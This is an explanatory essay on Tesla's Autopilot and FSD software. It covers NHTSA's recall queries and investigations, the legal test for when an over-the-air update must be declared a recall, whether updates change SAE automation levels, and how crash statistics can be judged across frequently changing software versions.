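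Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, questioned how much any monitoring could achieve. She told Fortune (2024) that her research found the driver's brain has little left to do once a car takes over the steering, and that many drivers rely on the system too much. She said a driver can face the road with open eyes and still "be a million miles away". If she is right, even a perfect camera would detect only drivers who look away.

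That would limit what checks and alerts can do, but some such remedies could still be stronger than others. In NHTSA's comparison, other makers' systems let drivers steer without switching the assistance off, which gives drivers something to do. For owners who chose the new setting, the Autosteer remedy made the consequences of an accidental override more obvious, but none of its five parts let drivers steer while the assistance stayed on.

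### Tesla's answers

Tesla's reply to NHTSA's questions was due on 1 July 2024. Tesla sent a first batch of answers that day and asked for confidential treatment of all of them. As a result, no public version was available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

The answers about the five parts of the remedy came later. NHTSA extended the deadline to 28 August for those answers and for others about the updates outside the recall and Tesla's use of human-factors research (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). Tesla had asked for time to adapt its files to the agency's new online portal. It then cited technical difficulties, and NHTSA gave it another week for some attachments (NHTSA, 2024). Tesla may have a good answer to each of the agency's concerns, including figures that show fewer crashes per mile,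 but the public has had no way to check.

RQ24009 was probably still open in late 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD that October, and CBT News's report on it listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems already under investigation, though it did not name the query. NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing decision since then, so the query may well still be open in December 2026, almost three years after the first cars received the remedy.

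## When must a software update be declared a recall?

Tesla sends recall remedies, new features and routine changes to its cars over the air. An update needs a recall notice if it fixes a safety defect the car already had, which can't be determined from the new software alone. A maker may change how a car brakes without filing anything if there was no defect, but it must file a notice if it enlarges a warning on a screen to fix one, as Tesla did in December 2023.

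### What counts as a safety defect

The U.S. Code's *Title 49 § 30102* defines a defect broadly, to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. A recall also requires that the defect be related to safety, which the law defines as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. The definition of a defect does not mention software, but NHTSA (2016) stated in guidance on automated safety technology that it treats software and later updates as vehicle equipment. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on decades of court rulings about wheels, carburettors and other parts.

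Under those rulings, a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The number only has to be more than trivial, and nobody has to find the engineering cause. Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. In 2016, seven years before the Autosteer recall, NHTSA warned that a system that lets drivers give up control might pose an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for a distracted driver having to take control back. When engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers the defect to exist even if nothing has yet failed on the road.

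A defect is normally safety-related only if it is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. If the hazard is grave enough, such as an engine fire, a very small expected number is enough. Courts have treated some defects, including those that cause a loss of control, as safety-related regardless of how many injuries they are likely to cause. NHTSA considers how likely, how frequent and how severe the hazard is, but it has not set a crash rate above which a driver-assistance feature is defective.

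### Who decides, and by when

The manufacturer usually decides whether a recall is required. Under 49 U.S.C. § 30118, it must notify the government and owners when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. The Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises, can also order a recall, but only after publishing an initial decision and giving the manufacturer a chance to contest it. A negotiated recall, like both of Tesla's in 2023, avoids that procedure.

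Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), requires a manufacturer to file a notice within five working days of determining that a defect is safety-related. Tesla decided on the Autosteer recall on 5 December 2023 and filed the notice on 12 December, the last day allowed.

If the five-day deadline started only when a company decided that a defect existed, the company could evade it by never deciding. NHTSA (2021) therefore told Tesla in a letter that the five days run from when a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, citing a 1987 court ruling in a case against General Motors. This closes the loophole in principle, but outsiders can seldom tell when a company should have known, because the company holds most of the crash logs and test results.

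### What a recall adds to an update

Tesla was technically able to send out each of its software recall remedies without telling NHTSA. The cars would have run the same software, but Tesla would have had fewer obligations.

A recall creates a public record. The manufacturer has to state how many vehicles may have the defect, what percentage of them it estimates do, and what the risk is. It also has to give a chronology of the events that led to its decision, including warranty claims and field reports. The public knows about the 18 warranty claims before the FSD Beta recall because Tesla had to list them.

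Owners must get a notice that clearly describes the defect, gives an evaluation of the risk, and explains how to get a free remedy. The notice also explains how to complain to the government if the manufacturer doesn't provide the remedy for free. If too few owners respond, NHTSA can order a second notice.

The manufacturer must then report its progress for eight quarters and file annual reports for three more years. This requirement produced the eight quarters of Autosteer figures. NHTSA must publish completion rates each year, so outsiders can see what share of the recalled vehicles has been fixed.

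In a recall, the law also regulates the remedy. The U.S. Code's *Title 49 § 30120* says the manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. If the manufacturer chooses repair and does not do it adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or give the refund. NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has met its duties, and order it to do more if it has not. The agency can investigate a defect whether or not there has been a recall, but with an ordinary update, the manufacturer has not declared a defect against which anyone could judge the new software.

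### Improvement or repair?

Carmakers used to put most improvements into the next model year. Existing owners got new parts mainly when something had broken or was dangerous, so it was fairly obvious which changes were repairs. Over-the-air updates deliver both improvements and repairs to the same car, often in one package, as FSD Beta 11.3.1 did.

An update that makes a car safer doesn't by itself make the previous version defective. If it did, every safety improvement would require a recall of the version before it. But a company can truthfully describe almost any repair as an improvement.

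Driving software also tends to improve gradually. Suppose one version misses a parked vehicle once in 10,000 encounters and the next misses one in 20,000. If the first rate posed an unreasonable risk, the new version is a remedy and the company must notify its customers; otherwise, it is an ordinary improvement. The law sets no numerical threshold, and the company that makes the decision would also face the bad publicity from a recall.

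A stricter rule, however, could make drivers wait longer for safety improvements. If NHTSA required a notice for every change that reduced crashes, a maker might hold back small improvements or save them up for one large release.

### The emergency-light update of 2021

In late September 2021, about six weeks after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla updated some of its cars to detect flashing emergency lights in low light. If a car detected them while Autopilot was on, it would alert the driver and change its speed. Tesla had not filed a recall notice for the update when NHTSA wrote to the company on 12 October.

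The agency wrote to Tesla that any "manufacturer issuing an over-the-air update that mitigates a defect" posing an unreasonable safety risk must file a notice. It asked which incidents had prompted the update, which models had received it, and why others could not. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal basis. Tesla faced fines of up to $22,992 a day if it failed to answer.

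Philip Koopman said in Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* that NHTSA clearly wanted a recall. But in its letter to Tesla, NHTSA explained the duty to recall and asked questions, and did not say that it had found a defect.

The case against a recall was reasonable. A Level 2 feature relies on the driver to deal with what it misses, and in the crashes for which there was video, the driver had time to see the scene. The update gave Autopilot a new ability to recognise emergency lights, and the old version was not necessarily defective for lacking it.

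I think NHTSA had the better argument, at least for demanding an explanation.

Under the court rulings, normal operation includes foreseeable inattention by the driver, and people had been hurt in repeated crashes of the same kind. The update targeted the scenes where those crashes happened, but only some models received it. Owners of the other cars arguably needed a notice most, since no download would help them.

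NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash under investigation, whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. That was probably the most useful question in the letter. Tesla would have struggled to call the update a minor improvement if it would have prevented most of the crashes, though an update that would have prevented almost none of them was not much of a remedy.

When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it mentioned the request but did not say whether the update had needed a notice. Its list of crashes included one at Desert Center, California, in January 2022, more than three months after Tesla began sending out the update. NHTSA did not say whether that car had the new software. The Autosteer recall of December 2023 addressed the drivers' inattention but did not settle whether Tesla should have filed a notice for the lights.

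The letter may still have had an effect, since Tesla decided on the recall for the false-braking fault in FSD Beta two weeks after NHTSA sent it. But that was a much easier case, because the software had plainly malfunctioned.

### Updates outside the Autosteer recall

The question came up again in April 2024, when NHTSA opened its query into whether Tesla's Autosteer remedy was adequate. Besides the remedy, Tesla had released updates that appeared to address problems from NHTSA's earlier investigation. NHTSA called these "non-remedy updates" and wanted to know why Tesla had neither included them in the recall nor treated them as remedies for a separate safety defect.

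The update meant to reduce aquaplaning crashes shows why it is hard to decide when an update must be declared a recall. In the recall notice, Tesla had defined the defect as weak controls against driver misuse. Sliding on a wet road is a different problem, and it also happens when humans are steering. On that reasoning, Tesla had improved how its cars handled wet roads and had no defect to declare.

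NHTSA had counted 145 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot lost traction, which is more than a trivial number, and its guidance treats defects that cause a loss of control as especially serious. The key question is whether Autopilot contributed to the crashes, for example by holding its speed when an attentive driver would have slowed down. Comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot on similar wet roads would help answer this, but NHTSA did not have the mileage figures to do so. Courts have accepted comparisons with similar vehicles as evidence of a defect.

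Because the aquaplaning update was not part of the recall, Tesla has no duty to report how many cars have it. The 98.8 per cent completion rate for the Autosteer remedy does not show that number.

### Actually Smart Summon

Actually Smart Summon moves a Tesla a short distance through a car park while its owner watches and controls it from a phone. NHTSA began investigating the feature in January 2025 after several crashes and closed the case in April 2026. By then, Tesla had released six relevant updates without filing a recall.

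NHTSA had received 159 incident reports about Tesla's remote-driving feature, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) put the number of crashes at about 100. The cars mostly hit gates, posts and parked vehicles, often just after starting to move. Nobody was hurt, no airbags deployed and no cars needed towing. In two cases, snow covered the front cameras and the car clipped an unoccupied car in the next space. The updates were meant to help the cars detect blocked cameras and react to moving objects such as gates.

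NHTSA's reason for the closure, as quoted by NTD, was "low incident occurrence and low incident severity". That fits the legal test, under which a rare and minor hazard may not be an unreasonable risk. Both headlines connect the closure with either the updates or the low risk, but NHTSA's quoted reason is not a finding that the updates worked. Neither article gives incident rates from before and after the updates.

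NHTSA's decision looks reasonable, given that the investigation lasted 15 months and only a tiny fraction of Summon sessions had led to an incident. A critic could still object that the law also covers the risk of accidents in which nobody is hurt, and that a car unable to detect a post might one day fail to detect a small child. The lack of injuries so far doesn't completely answer this objection, because the test is about future harm.

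Without a recall, Tesla did not have to write to owners about the risk. NHTSA found that people often could not see all the way round the car, and in both snow incidents the owner let it keep moving without a clear view. A letter explaining this might have prevented some of the crashes that Tesla was trying to prevent with software.

The number of crashes on record is a poor guide to whether Tesla filed a notice:

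| Update | Harm on record | Recall notice |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-light detection, September 2021 | 11 crashes under investigation, with 17 injuries and one death | None when NHTSA wrote in October 2021 |
| Correction of false braking, October 2021 | 39 customer reports, no known crashes | Yes |
| FSD Beta driving changes, March 2023 | 18 possibly related warranty claims, no known injuries or deaths | Yes |
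| Actually Smart Summon, 2025–2026 | About 100 crashes, no injuries | None |

Some of this follows from the law, which gives more weight to a serious future hazard than to many minor crashes. The false-braking fault was also easy to identify as a defect. The emergency-light update is harder to explain, because it had the worst record of the four but no recall notice.

### What a driver learns

Release notes can be quite informative about what changed, as they were about yellow lights in FSD Beta 11.3.1, but the maker does not have to explain in them why it made the change or say whether anyone had crashed. A driver who reads that a car has become better at detecting blocked cameras cannot tell from the notes that 159 incident reports preceded the improvement.

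A recall notice must identify the defect and the danger. It goes to the registered owner, while release notes appear on the touchscreen for whoever is in the car. Someone who borrows the car may see the notes and never hear of the recall. The owner may get the letter after the update has installed, when it is mainly useful for telling them that the car used to be less safe than it seemed.

Neither document has to tell the driver how well the new software works.

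### The dispute over the word

Elon Musk objects to calling an over-the-air update a recall, and he has a point, because in ordinary English the word suggests that the product has to go back to its maker. Most owners of the two million cars in the Autosteer recall only had to let an update install. In the false-braking recall, nearly every car had the corrected software before Tesla filed the notice, so owners had almost nothing left to do. People who get used to recalls that need no effort may ignore one that requires a trip to the garage.

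A news headline in The Drive, *Feds Order Tesla to Justify OTA Updates Instead of Recalling Cars*, presents updates and recalls as alternatives, but an update can be the remedy in a recall.

NHTSA's position is that a defect triggers the duty to notify and remedy, whatever the method of repair. The wording of the law supports this. The section that creates the duty never uses the word "recall", and the law allows a manufacturer to choose repair without requiring that it be done in a workshop.

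The duty to declare a recall still matters when the remedy is a download. In the FSD Beta recall, Tesla had to tell owners of cars with the older Tegra processor about the problem. They could not yet install the new software, so release notes would not have helped them. After the Autosteer recall, when cars with the new software kept crashing, NHTSA had a declared defect and a promised remedy to examine.

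Musk's objection is therefore a good argument for a different name, such as "safety defect notice", but not for dropping the notice, the progress reports or the government's power to question the remedy, since all three would be just as useful under another name.

The U.S. Code lists no amendment to the notification duty after November 2021, when Congress added the current schedule of progress reports but did not define when an update needs a notice. NHTSA was still dealing with the question case by case in July 2026, when it asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) whether the company would file a recall for each relevant change to FSD and, if not, why.

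## Does an update change the feature's automation level?

An update usually doesn't change a feature's automation level. The level describes how the feature and a human divide the driving, and most updates don't change that division, even if the car behaves very differently afterwards. The level changes only when the maker gives the human a different job, with one exception at the top of the scale.

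The 2021 edition of J3016 has no rule about software updates, so whether an update changes a feature's level has to be worked out from its definitions. SAE International published a new edition in September 2026 with plainer short descriptions of the levels. Level 2, for example, is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". In both editions, the human's role depends on the feature's design.

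### How to test an update

SAE International classifies a feature by whether it steers, controls speed, or does both at once, and whether it also detects and responds to everything on the road that matters. The level also depends on whether the feature can get the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong, and whether it works only in limited operating conditions. An update changes the level only if it changes one of these criteria's answers.

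Each level sets minimum capabilities, which a feature can far exceed. A Level 2 feature may become so good that the driver rarely intervenes, but it remains Level 2 as long as its design relies on the driver. A Level 3 feature that can stop safely by itself in most situations, but not all, is still Level 3. A bad update doesn't lower a feature's level either. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't handle.

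SAE International defines a feature as a function at one automation level, within one set of operating conditions. Under that definition, a maker that changes the level has replaced the feature with another one, even if the name stays the same.

### Four kinds of update

| What the update changes | Example | What changed | What stayed | Did the level move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | FSD Beta recall, February 2023 | Handling of yellow lights, stop signs, speed limits and turn-only lanes | Driver supervises constantly | No, still 2 |
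| Driver monitoring | Autosteer recall, December 2023 | Warnings, checks and suspensions | Driver supervises constantly | No, still 2 |
| Operating conditions | FSD Beta 11.3, 2023 | Feature also works on highways | Driver supervises constantly | No, still 2 |
| The human's role | Tesla's driverless Robotaxis | Nobody in the car has to supervise | Most of the Model Y's hardware | Yes, from 2 to at least 3 |

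In the February recall notice, Tesla described the driver's duty as the same for "all SAE Level 2 driver support features". The remedy may have changed how often a driver had to intervene at a yellow light, but it did not change that duty.

Driver monitoring doesn't affect a feature's automation level, because SAE International treats it as a countermeasure against misuse. Tesla could have removed every check on the driver and Autosteer would still have been Level 2. Some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver stops responding. The feature remains Level 2 because it still needs a supervising driver, even though a Level 4 feature does something similar when it reaches its limits. The definition of Level 2 also doesn't mention hands, so an update could let drivers take their hands off the wheel without changing the level, if they still had to watch the road.

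With version 11.3, FSD Beta drivers had to supervise unfamiliar software at highway speeds. The update changed the feature's "usage specification", SAE International's term for the automation level and operating conditions together, but the level stayed the same.

Driverless features can also gain new territory without changing level. In October 2026, for example, Tesla enlarged its Robotaxi service area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). A Level 4 feature becomes Level 5 only if it loses all its limits and can drive wherever a typical human driver could, although the people on board are passengers at both levels.

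An update that only switches off the attention warnings does not move a feature from Level 2 to Level 3 or 4. The feature must also detect and handle what the driver used to catch, and recognise when it is about to leave its operating conditions. The maker must also give the human instructions for the new role.

### From supervised driving to Robotaxis

Tesla's closest example of that change is its Robotaxi service. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000, including Model Ys and Cybercabs, and describes them as having "the Automated Driving System (ADS) engaged". J3016 uses that term only for Levels 3 to 5.

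The file is the start of a review, based on an allegation and three videos, and NHTSA has not made a finding about the cars' level. An empty driver's seat doesn't settle whether they are Level 3 or Level 4. SAE International allows a Level 3 car to have nobody in the driver's seat if someone elsewhere is ready to take over remotely when the car requests it. If the remote person only gives advice, such as a route around roadworks, the car can be Level 4. NHTSA's file does not cover Tesla's remote staff, so it supports placing the cars above Level 2 but not choosing between Levels 3 and 4.

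Some Robotaxis are Model Ys with hardware very similar to the ordinary version's, but this doesn't show that an update turned a family car into a driverless one. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that the Robotaxi Model Y has the same Hardware 4 computer as customers' cars. Tesla adds a communications module and a washer for the rear camera.

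Tesla's Robotaxis and customer cars run related but different versions of FSD. A summary in Tesla's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language transcript of an earnings call, describes the two versions as having largely the same algorithm architecture. By July 2026, however, the Robotaxis were running early versions of FSD v15, which customers did not yet have. Those versions contained about 40 per cent of the planned improvements, according to IT之家. On another call, Tesla described v15 as "a complete overhaul of the software architecture". The Robotaxi and customer versions may therefore have had less in common by the summer of 2026 than the 2025 summary suggests.

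The Robotaxis show that Tesla can build a driverless service on hardware close to what it sells, but not that the software in customers' cars is ready to drive unsupervised or that any update has yet moved an owner's car out of Level 2.

In Tesla's *TSLA* (2025), a transcript of the third-quarter call, Elon Musk said that millions of existing cars would "with a software update become full self-driving cars". Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that a year later, Tesla was aiming to offer unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, and only to owners who add their cars to its managed fleet. The cars would drive unsupervised only where the Robotaxi service already operates, mostly in small parts of cities and largely away from highways. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*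 that the first would be Model Ys with FSD v15. Tesla does not expect to give v15 to cars with the older Hardware 3 computer.

If Tesla keeps to that plan, nobody on board an owner's car will need to supervise it while it works as a taxi inside the zone, but the owner will still have to watch the road when using FSD outside the zone. SAE International allows for one system to deliver features at several levels with much of the same hardware and software. The update would add a driverless feature and leave the supervised one at Level 2. But owners may find it hard to take supervision seriously in a car that also works as a driverless taxi.

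In the San Francisco Bay Area, Robotaxis still have safety drivers. Lambert says this is because Tesla does not want to give California's Department of Motor Vehicles the data required above Level 2. A safety driver does not by itself make a feature Level 2, because under J3016 a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The Bay Area version has the same level as the one that operates without supervision in Miami if they are the same feature, but it is Level 2 if it is designed to depend on the driver.

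### What changes while the label stays correct

Suppose a Level 2 feature makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. An update then reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives that far in a year now sees one mistake instead of 100, gets almost no practice at intervening, and starts to look away from the road. If the driver now catches only half of the mistakes, one gets through every 20,000 miles, so the update has cut the software's mistakes by 99% but the uncaught ones by only half. If the driver catches none, one gets through every 10,000 miles, the same as before the update.

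The figures are invented, but they show why an update can change the risk and the driver's habits while the feature remains Level 2. They also show that staying vigilant can become harder as the software improves.

Drivers' habits can also become outdated. A driver may learn over several months that the car brakes late at one junction, and keep a foot ready there. After an update, the car may handle that junction well but brake late at another, where the driver has learned to relax. According to the February 2023 notice, Tesla had customers acknowledge their duty to supervise before they first used FSD Beta. The notice contains no mention of asking them again when the software changed.

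### Are the levels too coarse?

One complaint about automation levels is that a single level covers too wide a range of features. Autosteer stayed at the same level after a recall over its controls against misuse, and NHTSA found large differences between Tesla's Level 2 system and other makers'. In-between labels such as "Level 2-Plus" are meant to distinguish more capable features from basic ones.

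Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, discussed the 2021 revision in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (Brooke and Visnic, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, 2021). She rejected the extra labels, saying, "There are no in-betweens!" She admitted that J3016 had been controversial from the start and called it a convention that "could be other than it is" but was at least comprehensive and coherent.

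The other reply to the complaint is that a level was never meant to measure safety. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) reports that J3016 began as a common terminology and later expanded to recognise the human's role. In the 2021 edition, SAE International states that the numbers do not rank features by merit or sophistication, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. In the 2026 edition, it says outright that the document "is not a safety standard".

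That is a good defence of J3016, but it doesn't help a driver who has little other information. Finer levels wouldn't help much either. A driver told that a feature is Level 2.5 might not know how closely to watch the road, whereas a whole number at least gives a clear answer. The driver lacks information about the particular version, which the levels were not designed to provide because they describe how driving is divided between the driver and the system.

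### Who has to reclassify a feature?

In the United States, apparently nobody has to reclassify a feature after an update. No authority has to approve the manufacturer's choice of level before sale, so none has to review it afterwards. NHTSA can still investigate a dangerous feature and seek a recall, whatever its level. European authorities, by contrast, may have to reassess a system that has changed.

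Outsiders could not easily determine a feature's automation level after an update without the manufacturer's help. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from an industry research consortium called the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, sets out a method for sorting features into levels. Using it correctly requires the manufacturer's description of how people should use the feature. An outsider reviewing an update would need a current description, and might have to rely on the manufacturer to provide it.

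A maker's choice of level can affect its own legal obligations. SAE International notes that some state laws define "autonomous" to mean roughly Level 3 and above, and California's data requirement, as Lambert describes it, starts above Level 2. The maker may therefore have a reason to keep a feature at Level 2 even when the software could do more.

FSD is a difficult case because Tesla has said for years that it intends customers' cars to drive unsupervised. Under J3016, a feature's level depends on the intended design of the production version, even while the feature is still being tested. A critic could therefore argue that FSD is an unfinished Level 4 feature and that customers are its test drivers. The argument for Level 2 is that the released feature is designed for a supervising driver, and plans for a later version don't change what this one requires. The Level 2 reading seems better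 for someone in the car today, who has to watch the road either way, but it lets Tesla decide when, if ever, to reclassify the feature. Tesla had about 1,000 Robotaxis in October 2026, by NHTSA's estimate, and 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in the second quarter of that year, according to Tesla.

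## How can anyone tell how safe a feature is when its versions keep changing?

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. If a maker keeps rewriting a feature, both numbers have to come from the same version. Otherwise the rate combines different versions, including some that nobody uses any more.

NHTSA is trying to sort out such a mixture in EA26002, its investigation of how FSD copes with poor visibility.

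### Nine crashes in poor visibility

FSD relies only on cameras to monitor the road, and low sun, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla therefore added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA wants to know whether the system detects the problem and whether the warning leaves the driver enough time to respond.

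The agency opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. When it upgraded the inquiry on 18 March 2026, it was looking at nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 cars. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions or warn about them until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

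The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if the cars had been running it.

"Affected" could mean that the car would have avoided the crash, or only that the driver would have had a slightly earlier warning. Even if it means the first, the update would have made no difference to the other six. The analysis also covers crashes that happened under older software, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the update might cause.

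In March 2026, 21 months after Tesla started work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla had also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents.

### Reconstructing six years of software

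On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including the one about whether Tesla would file a recall for each relevant change. NHTSA sent many of the others to try to find out what the software was at a given moment.

For each crash, the agency wants the FSD version, the car's firmware, and the time between the last visibility warning and the crash. It also asks whether the car had a capability Tesla calls "direct photon counting", and for Tesla's assessment of whether that capability would have helped. When NHTSA closed the preliminary inquiry, it noted that Tesla had described the capability on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

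Knowing the version number is little use without knowing how that version worked, so NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe every sensing strategy FSD used from 2020 to 2026 and how each used cameras and other sensors. For each strategy, NHTSA also asked how long the software took to detect an obscured view and how long it then took to alert the driver. A late warning might result from slow detection in one version and from a delay in alerting the driver after detection in another.

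According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In one request, the agency asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A silent yellow alert seems easier to miss. But if the old alarm often went off for no good reason, drivers may have learned to ignore it, and the change might have done less harm than that suggests.

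The agency also asks which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce false alarms, and whether those updates made the system miss more real hazards. This trade-off is common in detection software. If the software requires stronger evidence that something is blocking the view, it gives fewer false alarms but detects real problems later or misses them.

NHTSA says that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in internal documents. A regression is normally something that worked in the old version and fails or gets worse in the new one. The agency asks for Tesla's own definition, any formula, and whether either has changed over the years, since a new definition could make the number of regressions fall without any improvement in the software.

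It also asks for comparisons between versions and for tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla stopped using radar.

NHTSA's request for mileage is less thorough. It asks for monthly totals since July 2024 for each car model, divided between FSD, Autopilot, manual driving and other modes. It does not ask for totals by FSD version, so the data alone would not give a crash rate for any version. The totals also start seven months after the fatal crash. Investigators could combine them with release dates, but several versions are on the road at once, so this would not fully separate the mileage by version.

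Meanwhile, the software keeps changing. NHTSA asked Tesla to include any relevant changes it might send to cars in the next 120 days.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about regressions and the version in each crash. Tesla had said it needed six more weeks to find and compile the material. Its answers do not appear to be public, so there is still no public reply to the agency's account of the 2024 warning and of the terms Tesla uses internally.

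### The year Tesla dropped radar

Several requests stem from Tesla's decision in 2021 to leave radar out of new cars, starting that May. Until then, its cars had used a forward-facing radar along with cameras. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects by bouncing radio waves off them, so glare does not affect it and fog affects it much less than it does a camera. In May, Tesla also sent the first version of the degradation detection system to both new and existing cars.

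Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla, reports Elon Musk's case against ordinary radar in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In messages to its editor, Musk agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes. He argued that ordinary radar had become a source of noise and that cars would be safer without it. This argument is at least plausible, because a car can brake unnecessarily when its radar registers a bridge as an obstacle.

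Organisations that rated cars had to decide whether their old results still applied. NHTSA removed its check marks for four safety technologies, including forward collision warning and automatic braking, from its consumer listings for the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y cars built from 27 April 2021. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, withdrew its top safety award from the new cars, and Consumer Reports, a consumer testing organisation, withdrew its "Top Pick" label from the Model 3. The Institute and Consumer Reports restored them that summer, after tests showed that the new system could still warn and brake.

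This was a sensible way to handle a changed product, and it was quick because testers can check automatic braking on a track. But Tesla had announced that it was removing a physical part. An over-the-air update can change how the same car brakes without removing anything, and a rating body may have no reason to test it again. The track tests also could not show how well the cameras would work over years of fog and low sun.

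NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document "almost certainly" contains analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. That may be right, but only the title is public. A comparison with radar could show what Tesla knew when it made the document, but it would not measure how well the current cameras and software work.

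### How many miles does one version need?

Suppose people die in crashes involving a certain version at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). If the version has covered *n* miles without a death, statisticians can work out how high *r* could be before that record became unlikely, which usually means a chance of less than 5 per cent. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*n*.

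In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To rule out a higher rate, a version would have to be driven about 275 million miles without a death.

In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla claimed that its cars around the world drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 32 hours, but this includes all the driving that people do themselves.

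FSD covers fewer miles. If each of the 1.48 million subscribers used it for 500 miles a month, which is only an assumption, they would drive 740 million miles a month and reach 275 million in 11 days.

But they would not all be using the same version. On the same assumption, a version that ran on a tenth of those cars for six weeks would collect about 100 million miles, too few to tell how safe it was even if nobody died. Some versions are withdrawn much sooner. In October 2021, Tesla cancelled the version with the false-braking fault within a day of releasing it.

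A good version could also easily fail this test. At the 2013 rate, there would be an average of three deaths in 275 million miles. A version twice as safe would average 1.5, and would have only about a 22 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. If one death occurred, it would need about 435 million miles in total to rule out the 2013 rate.

Passing would not prove much either. The US average includes old cars, motorcycles and drunk drivers, so a new car with a sober driver ought to do better. Most of the miles would also be in clear weather. If one mile in a hundred involves glare, fog or dust, only 2.75 million of the 275 million miles would be in the conditions at issue in EA26002.

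### Why adding versions together hides regressions

Combining versions gives more miles to analyze, but it can hide a dangerous update. Suppose version A covers 900 million miles with 0.5 deaths per 100 million, and version B then replaces it and covers 100 million miles at a rate of 2. Together they would be expected to have 6.5 deaths in a billion miles, or 0.65 per 100 million. That combined rate is well below the 2013 average, even though the rate for version B, which is now in the cars, is nearly twice that average and four times the rate for version A.

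Pooling can also be unfair to the maker. If B were the safer version, A's crashes would keep the combined rate high long after Tesla had fixed the problem.

Discarding all the old data at every release would waste useful evidence. If an update only changes how the car parks, earlier motorway miles should still be good evidence about motorway driving. But the maker needs to show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is harder when one network controls many kinds of driving. It would be harder still for FSD v15, which Tesla has called a complete overhaul.

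### Counting things that happen more often

An owner deciding whether to install an update mostly wants to know whether it is worse than the version already in the car. Deaths are too rare for the owner to learn this from death rates in time. The table shows roughly how far cars would have to drive on each of two versions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between them at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The first rate is the US death rate for 2013, and the other two are invented.

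| Event | Rate on the old version | Miles on each version to detect a doubling | Miles on each version to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 2.2 billion | 40 billion |
| Serious crash | 1 per million miles | 25 million | 430 million |
| Driver has to take over to avoid danger | 1 per 1,000 miles | 25,000 | 430,000 |

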